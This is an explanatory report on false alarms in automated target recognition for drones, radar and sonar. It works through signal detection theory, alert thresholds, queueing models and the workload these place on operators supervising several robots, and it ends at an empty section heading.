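# False alarms in automated target recognition and the load they put on operators of autonomous systems

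## How automated target recognition works and how its errors are counted

Automated target recognition (ATR) is software that finds and labels objects of interest in data from a camera, radar or other sensor. Much of it comes from military work on finding vehicles and weapons, and closely related software now helps rescue teams search for missing people with drones and deminers search for mines. In most of these uses, the software shows possible targets to an operator instead of acting on them itself. The operator, who supervises one or more machines, judges whether each target is real. Each possible target shown to the operator is an alert, and an alert is a false alarm if no target is there. An operator running several robots has little time to check false alarms.

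Engineers use the term aided target recognition (AiTR) when a human confirms each result. *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* (Ratches, 2011) gives the last phase of a missile's flight as an example of fully automatic recognition, in which nobody checks the software's choice. The distinction is not strict in practice. According to *Definitions and Performance Measures*, the opening chapter of a textbook on ATR, most ATR systems are aided systems in the broader sense.

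### From image to alert

*Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated search-and-rescue system in which one operator is in charge of six drones. The drones sweep back and forth over a town, taking pictures in quick succession. A neural network draws a rectangle, or bounding box, around any region of a picture that might hold a person. Each box has a confidence score, which is higher the more the region resembles the people in the network's training images. A score of 0.8 can safely be read as an 80% chance that someone is there only if the training images resemble the place where the drone is flying and people are about as common in both.

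The software then compares the score with a threshold, the value above which it raises an alert. Barr and colleagues use two thresholds. If the score passes the higher one, the drone stops and the alert stays until the operator reviews it. If the score passes only the lower one, the operator gets a temporary alert while the drone scans further around the spot. If the extra pictures raise the score above the higher threshold, the alert becomes a lasting one; otherwise the software drops it. Finally, the operator looks at the drone's view and approves or rejects the find. Barr and colleagues added this check because, in preliminary tests, their network flagged things that were not people and missed people who were there.

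Many systems run a fast filter, called a prescreener, before the main classifier. The prescreener selects regions that stand out from their surroundings, and the classifier then tries to reject those that are only clutter, meaning background objects and textures that resemble targets to the sensor. A good prescreener leaves the classifier far fewer regions to examine. In an example from *Definitions and Performance Measures*, one prescreener has to send the classifier 8 candidates per image to catch 95% of the targets, and another has to send 64.

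Radar systems traditionally have three stages (prescreening, discrimination and classification). *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that early papers often used "detection" for prescreening alone, while later ones also include discrimination, which is meant to remove false alarms. Two papers can therefore report "detection" errors measured at different stages.

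Detection is the least specific of several judgements about a target. In Ratches's examples from ground combat, detection separates a target from clutter, classification separates tracked vehicles from wheeled ones, recognition separates a tank from a truck, and identification separates an M1 tank from a T-72. These labels are conventions, and projects vary in how they apply them. One military programme counted a person on foot as "identified" once the software had established that he was carrying a large weapon and not a farm tool or a piece of lumber. A rescue drone usually needs only to detect whether a person is present.

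### Four outcomes and three ratios

At that level, each view the software examines has one of four outcomes. Suppose a rescue team tests a detector by laying 50 dummies on open ground and flying a drone over them for an hour. The camera takes a picture every two seconds, 1,800 in all, and the pictures cover 2 square kilometres without overlapping. The software divides each picture into ten views and scores each one. The counts below are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for real ones.

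| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **View contains a target** | 40 hits | 10 misses | 50 |
| **View contains no target** | 359 false alarms | 17,591 correct rejections | 17,950 |
| **Total** | 399 | 17,601 | 18,000 |

Recall, also called hit rate or detection probability, is the share of the targets in view that the software flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of alerts that are real targets, here 40 out of 399, or about 10%. False-alarm probability is the share of target-free views that the software flags, here 359 out of 17,950, or 2%.

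Nine out of ten alerts from this detector would be false, because empty views outnumber views with a dummy by more than 350 to one. A manufacturer could still truthfully advertise that it finds 80% of targets and wrongly flags only 2% of empty views. Recall alone is even less informative, since software that flagged every pixel of every image would achieve 100%.

Error counts depend partly on how evaluators score alerts. They compare the alerts with a record of where the targets were, using a rule for what counts as a match. The rule might require an alert to fall within a set distance of the target, or its box to overlap the target's. If the software marks a point midway between two parked trucks, a strict rule counts that as a false alarm, but the mark might be good enough for a system that only has to draw an operator's attention to the right region. An alert on a civilian truck that is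 nearly identical to a military one can count as a hit, a false alarm or neither, depending on what the evaluators agreed beforehand.

### What "false-alarm rate" can mean

The phrase "false-alarm rate" causes more trouble than any of these choices because writers often leave out the unit, such as "per picture" or "per hour". On a single flight, the invented detector has a false-alarm rate of 0.02 per empty view, 0.2 per picture, 359 per hour and roughly 180 per square kilometre. Some people use the same phrase for the share of alerts that are false, which is 90% for this detector on the same flight.

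The per-view figure is particularly easy to change without improving anything. If the software had cut each picture into a hundred small views and raised the same 359 false alarms, the false-alarm probability would have dropped from 2% to 0.2%, but the operator would have had just as many false alarms to handle in the hour. Evaluators often choose a tile about the size of an average target and count how many fit in the images. *Definitions and Performance Measures* describes this count of opportunities as imprecise, and as making little sense for a camera that looks towards the horizon, because the picture contains sky and the ground recedes to a vanishing point.

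Counting false alarms by area or time also has problems. False alarms per square kilometre make sense for aircraft with cameras that look straight down, because the camera covers a known patch of ground. For sensors on the ground, evaluators usually count per square degree of the field of view. With video, a rock can produce 30 false alarms a second if every frame counts separately, or one if the software groups the detections. Very low rates are also hard to verify, because confirming 0.001 false alarms per square kilometre would require establishing what was on the ground over an area nearly the size of Connecticut.

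For an operator, the most useful measure may be the number of candidates to inspect before finding all the targets, which recall and false-alarm probability do not show directly. *Human-in-the-Loop Signature Bootstrapping for UAV Hyperspectral PFM-1 Mine Detection* (2026) reports this number for several detectors, using drone images that record many narrow bands of the spectrum and a simulated human reviewer. With the most efficient detector, the reviewer confirmed all seven target locations after nine candidates. Two other detectors needed 22 and 38, and variants of a fourth found several targets early but needed thousands of candidates to reach the last few. This ranking may not carry over to other minefields, since it comes from a single case study with seven targets.

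### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory is the standard explanation of why the threshold shouldn't simply be raised until the false alarms stop. It is a mathematical account, dating from the 1950s, of yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces it with the example of a person on a foggy street who has to judge from faint footsteps and a vague outline whether someone is approaching. The theory reduces all the evidence to one number, which tends to be higher when someone is there but varies from one occasion to the next. In ATR, that number is the confidence score.

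When plotted on the same axis, the scores of views that contain a target form one hump, and the scores of views that don't form another, further to the left. The humps overlap because some rocks score higher than some half-hidden people. The threshold is a vertical line through both humps. Recall is the fraction of the target hump's area to the right of the line, and false-alarm probability is the fraction of the non-target hump's area to the right of it.

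Discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two humps, in units of their standard deviation (the usual measure of a hump's width). At a d′ of 0 the humps coincide and the score is worthless. In a worked example by Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, d′ is 2 and the threshold sits half a standard deviation above the centre of the non-target hump, which gives a recall of 93% and a false-alarm probability of 31%. The calculation also runs backwards:

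d′ = z(recall) − z(false-alarm probability)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal (bell-shaped) curve. For the invented detector, this gives 0.84 − (−2.05), or about 2.9.

With d′ fixed at 2.9, we can calculate what the same hour's flight would have produced at other thresholds. The last row of the table shows a better detector for comparison.

| Setting | Dummies found (of 50) | False alarms | Precision |
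|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | 48 | about 2,260 | 2% |
| Original threshold | 40 | 359 | 10% |
| Higher threshold | 21 | 18 | 54% |
| Better detector, d′ = 4 | 45 | about 59 | 43% |

Lowering the threshold finds eight more dummies but adds about 1,900 false alarms. Raising it removes nearly all the false alarms but leaves more than half of the dummies undetected. No threshold improves both columns at once. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that getting more hits together with fewer false alarms requires less overlap between the two humps, which takes either a better detector or more information about each view. To get that information, the drone in Barr and colleagues' system makes a second pass and takes more pictures of a doubtful spot before the software classifies it.

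The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the whole trade-off between finding targets and raising false alarms. To draw one, an evaluator sorts the software's detections by confidence and works down from the highest, plotting the share of targets found so far against the number of false alarms so far. Strictly, the horizontal axis is false-alarm probability, though many ATR evaluators use a rate per area or per square degree. Changing the threshold moves the detector to another point on the same curve. A better detector has a curve closer to the top left corner, where recall is perfect and there are no false alarms.

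Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen target outscores a randomly chosen non-target. An area of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The invented detector would score about 0.98, even though 90% of its alerts are false.

Calculating d′ assumes that the scores for targets and non-targets follow normal curves of equal width. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal width particularly doubtful. If the widths differ, d′ changes with the threshold even though the overlap between the curves does not. A more practical problem is that an ROC curve describes performance on only one set of test images. Ratches calls this the bane of the technology, since a change in the target's condition, the background or the algorithm can change the result. A threshold that gave 2% false alarms in a test may therefore give a different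 rate elsewhere.

The same theory also describes people. Landy applies it to baggage screeners and doctors who read medical images. An operator who checks alerts also has a limited ability to tell a person from a rock on a screen and a personal threshold for saying yes.

### What else the operator does

Operators usually have other tasks besides checking alerts. In Barr and colleagues' simulation, they also revise the estimated chance of finding someone in each sub-area, set the drones' altitude, speed and alert thresholds, reassign drones, fly a stuck drone by hand, deal with malfunctions and read incoming intelligence messages. Without a software adviser to prompt them, operators seldom changed the scan settings once the search had begun. An early version of the interface showed the drones' alerts and the adviser's messages in separate tabs, and operators felt under pressure to answer the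 alerts and often missed important advice.

Operating real robots involves chores that simulations leave out. In the Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, teams of robots searched tunnels, urban underground spaces and caves for objects under a single human supervisor. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022) describes the supervisor's job on team CoSTAR, which NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory led. Setting up and deploying four robots involved about 60 tasks, many of them automated by the end, and each robot had more than 30 sensors and status readings to monitor. The supervisor decided whether to send each robot in and whether to debug or retry a failed task.

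Other teams in the competition divided the work differently. *CERBERUS* (2022) describes a team whose supervisor followed the map and the robots' image streams, approved or discarded the objects the robots detected, and reported by hand any they missed. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) reports that Team CSIRO Data61's supervisor could steer a robot directly, set waypoints for it, or order it to go somewhere or drop a communications relay, though the robots spent most of their time exploring on their own.

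Researchers call the number of robots one person can handle fan-out. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) stress that this number varies with the task, the interface and how the robots behave. They expect automation to take over most of the routine monitoring, which would leave the operator to assign tasks and deal with unforeseen problems. Each alert interrupts that work, so the invented detector, with 399 alerts in an hour from a single drone, would interrupt the operator about every nine seconds.

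## The mathematics of rare targets, thresholds and limited attention

An operator who gets an alert every nine seconds can keep up only if each check takes less than nine seconds and there is nothing else to do. In a real system, keeping up depends on how rare the targets are, where the alert threshold is set and how much time the operator's other duties leave for checking alerts.

Suppose that each hour a robot's software examines 40,000 views without a target and 10 with one. Its discriminability (d′) is 3, about the same as the invented drone detector's, and its scores for the two kinds of view follow normal curves of equal width. The operator always judges alerts correctly and needs 7.5 seconds to check each one, a figure taken from records of a real robot team.

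### Why most alerts are false

The base rate, p, is the share of all views that contain a target. Here it is 10 in 40,010, or roughly one in 4,000. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines the base rate with the detector's two error measures to give precision:

precision = p × recall / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false-alarm probability)

The top line is the share of all views that are hits, and the bottom line is the share of all views that raise any alert. The same rule is easier to use with odds:

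odds that an alert is real = odds that a view contains a target × (recall / false-alarm probability)

With a false-alarm probability of 0.01, this detector has a recall of 0.75, so an alert multiplies the odds that a target is real by 75. The odds started at 1 to 4,000, so even this strong evidence raises them only to about 1 to 53. On average, the operator has to check about 54 alerts for each real target found.

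| False-alarm probability | Recall | False alarms per hour | Precision | Time to check every alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.91 | about 2,000 | 0.5% | 4.2 hours |
| 0.01 | 0.75 | about 400 | 1.8% | 51 minutes |
| 0.001 | 0.46 | about 40 | 10% | 5.6 minutes |

At the lowest threshold (the top row), each hour of flying creates more than four hours of checking. At the highest, the operator can check an hour's alerts in under six minutes, but the software flags at most half of the targets. For half of the alerts to be real, the threshold would have to be so high that the software found fewer than two targets in ten. Finding 75% of the targets with half of the alerts real would require a better detector, with a d′ of about 4.2.

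When targets become rarer, precision falls but the number of false alarms stays the same, because that number depends on how many empty views the software examines. With one target an hour instead of ten, the middle threshold would still give 400 false alarms, but precision would fall from 1.8% to about 0.2%.

Cazares (2017), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, makes the same calculation for an imaginary air-cargo scanner that catches 90% of the threats and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless items. Only 90 of its 590 alarms, or 15%, are real. Cazares advises programme managers to use such a scanner as a prescreener for a second, more expensive one rather than reject it outright. The second scanner raises 108 alarms, of which 88 are real. Its task is easier because threats make up 15% of the items that reach it, compared with 1% of the original cargo. However, the example optimistically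 assumes that the second scanner clears 96% of the harmless items that the first wrongly flagged. Two scanners that measure similar things would probably share more of their mistakes.

The same problem is well known in other warning systems. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) explains that, because crashes are so rare, even a device that detects most impending crashes and has a low false-alarm probability gives drivers mostly false warnings, which they dislike. A stricter threshold does not necessarily restore the alarm's credibility because, as *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) notes, the share of true warnings is often low even for very good detectors with very strict thresholds. According to Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect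 Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, well over half the alarms may be false in some systems that warn air traffic controllers of possible collisions.

### Setting the threshold by cost

A well-chosen threshold can still give low precision, because if missing a target is much worse than checking a rock, it makes sense to accept many false alarms for each target. In signal detection theory, this becomes a rule based on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a given score is among targets than among non-targets. In the picture of two humps, it is the height of the target hump at that score divided by the height of the non-target hump.

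Staying silent about a view costs something only if the view contains a target, and raising an alert costs something only if it doesn't. An alert is therefore worth raising when the chance of a target times the cost of a miss is greater than the chance of no target times the cost of a false alarm. Putting Bayes' rule into that comparison gives the rule:

flag when likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

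Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give a more general version in which correct decisions can also have positive or negative values. In either version, the threshold rises when targets are rarer and falls when misses do more harm.

Roulston and Smith apply this kind of reasoning to the fable in *The boy who cried wolf*. On their figures, the shepherd boy should have called for help whenever he thought the chance of a wolf was at least 10%, and up to 90% of his calls could then have been false. The villagers lost patience when about 67% of his calls were false. The boy's best policy therefore depends on how the villagers respond, which a calculation of costs and losses alone leaves out.

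Suppose that, in the worked example, a miss does as much harm as 1,000 false alarms. The first factor in the rule is 4,000 and the second is 1/1,000, so the software should flag any view with a likelihood ratio above 4. For normal curves of equal width, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is d′x − d′²/2, where x is the score in standard deviations above the centre of the non-target curve. Setting this equal to the natural logarithm of 4 gives a threshold of x = 1.96, a false-alarm probability of about 0.025 and a recall of 0.85. The operator gets about 1,000 false alarms an hour, which take just over two hours to check.

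Placing a higher value on each target increases the operator's load. A rescue team might reasonably say that overlooking a survivor is as bad as 10,000 wasted checks of 7.5 seconds each. The rule would then produce about 4,600 false alarms an hour, which would take nearly ten hours to check.

The rule fails here because it does not account for the operator's limited attention. It assigns the same penalty to the thousandth false alarm of the hour as to the first and treats each view as a separate decision. An operator who spends 7.5 seconds on a rock has 7.5 seconds less for everything else in the queue, including any real targets. The penalty for a false alarm therefore depends on how many other alerts are waiting, and nobody can set it before choosing the threshold.

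### Fifteen minutes of attention

Suppose instead that the operator can spend 15 minutes of each hour on alerts, enough to check 120, and checks them in random order. In addition to the earlier thresholds, the table includes the one from the cost rule and the one that produces exactly 120 alerts. The last column shows the results if the operator starts with the highest-scoring alerts.

| False-alarm probability | Alerts per hour | Share checked | Targets found, random order | Targets found, highest scores first |
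|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 2,010 | 6% | 0.5 | 5.9 |
| 0.025 (cost rule) | about 1,000 | 12% | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| 0.01 | about 410 | 29% | 2.2 | 5.9 |
| 0.0029 (fills the time) | 120 | 100% | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 0.001 | about 45 | 100% | 4.6 | 4.6 |

When the operator checks alerts in random order, the lowest threshold gives the worst result. The software flags nine of the ten targets, but the operator reaches only 6% of the alerts and so finds about half a target an hour. The cost rule does little better. With the highest threshold, the software misses more than half of the targets, but the operator still finds 4.6 because there is time to check every alert, with more than nine minutes to spare.

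The best threshold produces just as many alerts as the operator has time to check. When there are more alerts than that, the number of targets found is 120 times the precision, so raising the threshold helps. Once the operator can check every alert, raising it further only removes targets from the list. At the best threshold, the operator finds 5.9 targets.

The cost rule can still work if the penalty for a false alarm is raised until the operator can handle the alerts in 15 minutes. In this example, that means treating a miss as about 90 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of 1,000 times. The lower ratio reflects how little time the operator has, not the value of a survivor, and it would change if the operator's other duties did.

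Extra checking time would help less than a better detector. Doubling the time to 30 minutes, and lowering the threshold to match, would raise the number of targets found from 5.9 to 6.8. Improving the detector's d′ from 3 to 4 would raise it from 5.9 to 8.9 with no extra time.

### Sorting alerts by score

A low threshold reduces the number of targets found because the operator takes the alerts in random order. If the operator takes the alerts with the highest scores first, the first 120 are the same whether the software has flagged 120 views or 2,010, and the operator finds 5.9 targets either way. A low threshold then only adds alerts to the bottom of the list, where the operator can ignore them. A threshold that is too high still causes missed targets, because sorting cannot recover a target the software never flagged.

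Sorting alerts by score works only if the scores help distinguish targets from false alarms among the alerts. A network that gives nearly everything it flags a score of 0.99 may separate alerts from non-alerts well, but sorting its alerts is no better than shuffling them. Scores from different robots also have to be comparable. If one camera makes rocks look more like people, its rocks will rank above people seen by the other cameras.

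Sorting alerts by score is harder during a mission than after it, because new alerts keep arriving. The operator can always check the highest-scoring alert first, but an alert for a half-hidden person with a mediocre score may then wait indefinitely if higher-scoring rocks keep appearing. The arithmetic also doesn't show how well people use a ranked display, which has to be tested with operators.

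### Alerts as a queue

Alerts that arrive while the operator is busy form a queue. The share of the operator's time that they use is

share of time used = arrival rate × checking time

At a false-alarm probability of 0.01, one robot produces about 407 alerts an hour, which take up 85% of the operator's time at 7.5 seconds each. A second identical robot would raise this to 170%, and the queue of alerts would grow for as long as both robots kept working. At a false-alarm probability of 0.001, each robot takes up 9.3% of the operator's time, so an operator with no other duties could in principle supervise ten.

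Trouble starts before the share reaches 100%, because alerts arrive irregularly. If they arrive at random and every check takes the same time, a standard result of queueing theory gives the average wait before a check begins:

average wait = checking time × share / (2 × (1 − share))

At the highest threshold, an alert waits about 11 seconds on average with eight robots and about 50 seconds with ten. With eleven, alerts require more than 100% of the operator's time, so each alert tends to wait longer than the one before and there is no stable average.

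An operator who has 15 minutes an hour for alerts runs out of time when a third robot is added. The team can add more robots only by raising the threshold each time, so that the alerts still fit into 120 checks. The next table assumes that each robot searches new ground with the same density of targets.

| Robots | Targets in view per hour | Targets found in 120 checks | Share of targets found |
|---|---|---|---|
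| 1 | 10 | 5.9 | 59% |
| 2 | 20 | 10.0 | 50% |
| 4 | 40 | 16.6 | 41% |
| 8 | 80 | 26.4 | 33% |

Eight robots find more than four times as many targets as one, so adding robots is worthwhile if the aim is to find as many targets as possible. But with eight robots, the team finds only a third of the targets that the robots pass. The missed targets matter a great deal if a rescue coordinator crosses an area off the map once a robot has searched it.

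So far, each check has taken a fixed time, but operators can hurry. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (Srivastava, Surana and colleagues, 2013) models an operator who uses evidence collected by a drone to decide whether anything unusual is happening in each of several regions. The evidence arrives as a steady drift mixed with random noise, so a longer look gives a more reliable judgement. The chance of a correct decision follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. Every item in the queue loses value while it waits, and software advises the operator how long to spend on the current one.

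When items have no deadlines, the queue stays stable only if the average time per item is no longer than the average gap between arrivals. Because the first moments of a look add little on an S-shaped curve, it can be better to examine some items properly and skip others than to give every item an equal, shorter look. When the penalty for delay is very high, the best policy in the model is to spend no time on an item at all. This differs from an interface that requires the operator to approve or reject every alert.

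Other models include more kinds of work in the queue. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* treats tasks of all kinds as "customers" and treats operators, software agents and the vehicles themselves as "servers". Alerts therefore compete with route planning and repairs for the same person's time, and designers can track both the operator's workload and the progress of each task.

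### How many robots one person can handle

Estimates of fan-out usually start from neglect time, which is how long a robot performs acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to restore acceptable performance. If a robot can work alone for 80 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, an operator who moves from one robot to the next without a pause can handle five.

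In practice, operators need time to notice that a robot needs help and to work out what has happened. If this takes another 20 seconds, each robot effectively needs 40 seconds, and fan-out drops from five to three. In a simulation of several drones, Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found that including waiting times reduced predictions of how many drones one person could control by up to 67%.

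*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's*, a set of lecture slides by Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009), distinguishes three kinds of waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's model. A vehicle may wait while the operator understands and solves its problem, while the operator deals with other vehicles, or while the operator has yet to respond to a new situation. The last, a loss of situation awareness, accounted for most of the delay. Cummings and Mitchell also modelled management by exception, in which the drones carry out their own plans unless the operator objects. Predicted capacity was still 36% lower than in a model without waiting, even though this arrangement should remove most of the queueing. More autonomy therefore saves less of the operator's time than the reduction in commands would suggest. False alarms could plausibly add to this kind of delay, since each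 one draws the operator's attention to a place where nothing is happening, but this was not tested in the model.

In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme argue that average neglect and interaction times leave out too much, so their model also includes how long operators take to choose the next vehicle and which one they choose. It draws these from observed behaviour and simulates whole missions. They compared it with the performance of 64 people who directed teams of two, four, six and eight simulated vehicles. Each person had eight minutes to collect objects from a building before it blew up and destroyed any vehicles still inside. To pick up an object, the person had to find a US city on a map, a stand-in for interpreting a camera image.

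The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six vehicles but did not differ significantly between six and eight. Operators lost more vehicles with larger teams. For operators without software aids, the model reproduced the number of objects almost exactly and slightly overestimated the losses with six and eight vehicles. Some operators had an aid that suggested two possible cities and was right 70–75% of the time, others had vehicles that chose their own destinations, and a third group had both. Only the group with both collected significantly more objects than operators with neither. The task gave a point for each object and took one away for each lost vehicle, so extra vehicles could well stop helping at a different team size in a search where targets are rare and most alerts are false.

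### Human and alarm as two detectors

The software and the operator both make mistakes, so they are two imperfect detectors in series. An operator who never made mistakes would need the software only to save time. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed this arrangement with automated factories, flight decks and power-plant control rooms in mind. An automated monitor decides whether something is wrong. When it raises an alarm, the human can examine the data, confirm or reject the alarm, and act. Both receive noisy, partly correlated information, so whatever misleads the monitor is more likely to mislead the human too.

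Engineers usually choose the threshold that gives the alarm on its own the best combination of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold is not the best for the human and the alarm together. The pair's performance depended heavily on how the threshold interacted with how the human monitored, and they concluded that designers could gain a lot by considering the operator's workload when choosing the threshold. Wickens and Colcombe take the result to mean that the pair may do better than the human alone only when the false-alarm rate is relatively low. Designers typically set the threshold low anyway, because they assume that misses are worse than false alarms.

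Meyer and Kuchar calculate how much a human and an alarm can gain by working together. They assume that the human sees the evidence directly and also receives a yes-or-no signal from the alarm. The human should then use two thresholds, a lower one when the alarm sounds and a higher one when it is silent. The best gap between the thresholds depends only on how good the alarm is, not on the human's ability or how serious the errors are.

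Even with the best thresholds, the gains are modest. If the human and the alarm each have a d′ of 1, together they can reach about 1.3. Pairing the same human with an alarm whose d′ is 0.5 gives about 1.08, and an alarm whose d′ is 2 gives about 2.06, barely better than the alarm alone. Meyer and Kuchar offer an approximation:

combined d′ ≈ √(d′h² + d′a² − 0.3 × d′h × d′a)

Here d′h is the human's discriminability and d′a is the alarm's. The last term accounts for the information lost when the alarm gives only a yes-or-no signal. Without that loss, two detectors that each have a d′ of 1 would reach a combined d′ of 1.41 instead of 1.3, which is a reason to show operators the confidence score as well as the alert.

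These are upper limits, which people reach only if they give the alarm the right amount of weight. In the research that Meyer and Kuchar review, people usually change their threshold too little in response to an alarm. Trusting a poor alarm too much can make a person do worse than they would without it, and a person who trusts an excellent alarm too little can do worse than the alarm alone. The risk is greatest when either the person or the alarm is much better than the other.

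The analysis does not transfer directly to someone supervising several drones. In Meyer and Kuchar's analysis, the human also has evidence when the alarm is silent, whereas a drone operator may never look at the views that the software did not flag. An operator who never looks at them can reject false alarms but cannot recover misses, so the system's recall is the software's recall multiplied by the operator's. In the worked example, the chance of a target before the alert was 1 in 4,000. At a false-alarm probability of 0.01, the absence of an alert lowers it to about 1 in 16,000, so it is reasonable to skip any one unflagged view, but over the whole hour those views contain a quarter of the targets.

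### Where the assumptions fail

The calculations treat views as independent, but neighbouring pictures often show the same rock, and a scree slope may contain hundreds of similar ones. False alarms therefore tend to arrive in bursts. At the highest threshold, the software raises 40 an hour, and checking them takes less than a tenth of the operator's time. If 30 of them arrive during two minutes over a scree slope, checking them takes almost four minutes, and the last one waits more than a minute and a half. Overlapping pictures can also help, since a person the software misses in one may be easier to see in the next, but they help much less if the person is under a tree in all of them.

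Checking time also varies. A boulder in the open may take a second to dismiss, while a dark shape in a collapsed building may take a minute. This variation makes waits longer even if the average check still takes 7.5 seconds. A common assumption in queueing models is that checking times follow an exponential distribution, with many short checks and a few very long ones. The average wait is then twice as long as it would be if every check took the same time. An operator with ten robots would start checking an alert after about 100 seconds on average, instead of 50.

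The shape of the score curves matters most at high thresholds, where false alarms come from the extreme tail of the non-target curve. If that curve is 20% wider in the field than in the test, a threshold set to give 114 false alarms an hour, enough to fill the operator's 15 minutes, would give about 426. Counting alerts in the field and adjusting the threshold as conditions change is therefore safer than relying on the calculated value.

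Assuming that the operator never errs hides another base-rate problem. Suppose the operator accepts 90% of the real targets and wrongly accepts 2% of the false alarms. With the threshold that fills 15 minutes, the operator reports 5.3 real targets and 2.3 false ones, so about 30% of the reports that reach the rescue team are wrong. With a false-alarm probability of 0.01 and enough time to check everything, the operator would report 6.7 real targets and 8 false ones, so more than half of the reports would be wrong even though the operator judged 98% of the false alarms correctly. This calculation still assumes that the operator's error rates don't depend on the number of false alarms, but operators may respond differently as that number changes.

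Srivastava and colleagues allow for errors by treating each of the operator's judgements as evidence about a region. The drone is more likely to return to regions that seem suspicious, and the software declares a detection only when the accumulated evidence passes a threshold. This reduces the effect of a single mistake, but each return visit gives the operator something else to check.

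## Tests of target detectors outside the laboratory

The threshold calculations assumed that a detector's scores in the field follow the same curves as its scores in testing. Researchers who checked this with drones, radar and sonar mostly found that the curves differ. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) set a detector's threshold to give one false alarm per picture at one mountain location. The same threshold gave up to three per picture at locations new to the detector.

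Field conditions can change the scores a detector gives to targets or non-targets. Rocks or glare that resemble people raise the scores of non-targets, so more false alarms pass the existing threshold. Dust, distance or camouflage lower the scores of real targets, so the software misses them. A team that notices the misses may lower the threshold, which also causes more false alarms. Many of the tests described here measured only missed or mislabelled targets, so they give only indirect evidence of the effect on false alarms.

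### Early military experience

Military developers met these problems well before the current generation of neural networks. In his 2011 review, Ratches wrote that aided recognition was useful against plain backgrounds but produced an unacceptable number of false alarms in medium to heavy clutter. In ground combat, operators might get so many false alarms that they would switch the software off. False alarms could also endanger a crew, because firing at a false target gives away the crew's position. The software did somewhat better from the air, where altitude gives the distance to the ground and clutter looks less like vehicles. Ratches could not publish precise error rates because the article was unclassified.

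DARPA started the Target Recognition and Adaption in Contested Environments (TRACE) programme because pilots had to fly dangerously close to ground targets to confirm them by eye. Radar could image the targets from much further away, but DARPA considered the false-alarm rate "unacceptably high", whether a person or a machine interpreted the images. The programme has ended, and DARPA's public summary doesn't include the false-alarm rates or the programme's results.

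According to *Structural Prior Driven Regularized Deep Learning for Sonar Image Classification* (2020), even the best sonar target recognition software found most of the targets but often raised many false alarms in unfamiliar waters. The false alarms quickly overwhelmed operators, who also lost trust in software that flagged objects anyone could rule out at a glance. Many teams went back to inspecting the images by hand.

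### Clutter

More recent sonar tests show how many false alarms clutter can cause. In *Transformers and Ensembles for Object Detection in Sidescan Sonar Images*, Steiniger compared five neural networks on images from several sea trials. Side-scan sonar builds a picture of the seabed from echoes on either side of a vehicle's track. The 128 test images contained 211 objects, none of which appeared in the training data.

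The best network was trained first on a large collection of everyday photographs and then on sonar images. It found 99.5% of the objects but raised 178 false alarms per image. In total, it raised about 22,800 false alarms and found 210 objects, so fewer than one alert in a hundred was real. Adding a second network to classify each candidate reduced the false alarms to 33 per image, but it also lowered the share of objects found to 94.8% and still left more than 20 false alarms for every object found. Another pair of networks, with a stricter threshold, raised 0.45 false alarms per image but found only half of the objects.

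These figures may overstate how useful the software would be to a mine hunter, because 167 of the 211 objects were rocks, which counted as targets. Steiniger also doesn't state how much seabed an image covers, so readers can't convert the results into false alarms per square kilometre, which a survey team would need to estimate its workload.

Synthetic aperture sonar combines many echoes along the track into a sharper image, but clutter remains a problem. Zhang (2026), in *SCTD 3.0*, tested a recent detector on images from real marine surveys. The detector's average precision, a score out of 1 that rewards finding targets with few false alarms, was 0.71 across all classes of object but only 0.42 for spheres. Partly buried spheres appear as bright spots with blurred shadows, much like natural bright spots on the seabed. Zhang attributes higher false-alarm rates to gravel and rock in particular,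 but does not report separate rates for each type of seabed.

Clutter also tends to cause false alarms repeatedly in the same places. *Performance Optimization of YOLO-FEDER FusionNet for Robust Drone Detection* (2025) describes software that detects drones in camera footage. The developers mapped the false alarms in each camera's view and found clusters around reflections, irregular textures and fine background structures. Ignoring very small objects reduced the errors substantially. However, the developers removed small objects from both the list of real targets and the software's detections, so a site that needs to detect distant drones would not get the same benefit.

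Developers can't easily predict which backgrounds will cause false alarms. Ratches called a reliable measure of clutter one of the field's greatest unmet challenges, partly because what counts as clutter depends on the target. A bush might pass for a crouching person but not for a tank. Simulated images don't solve the problem. In tests Ratches describes, software found about as many targets in simulated images as in real ones, but its false-alarm rate was very different, probably because the simulated backgrounds contained different confusing objects.

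### Unfamiliar scenes

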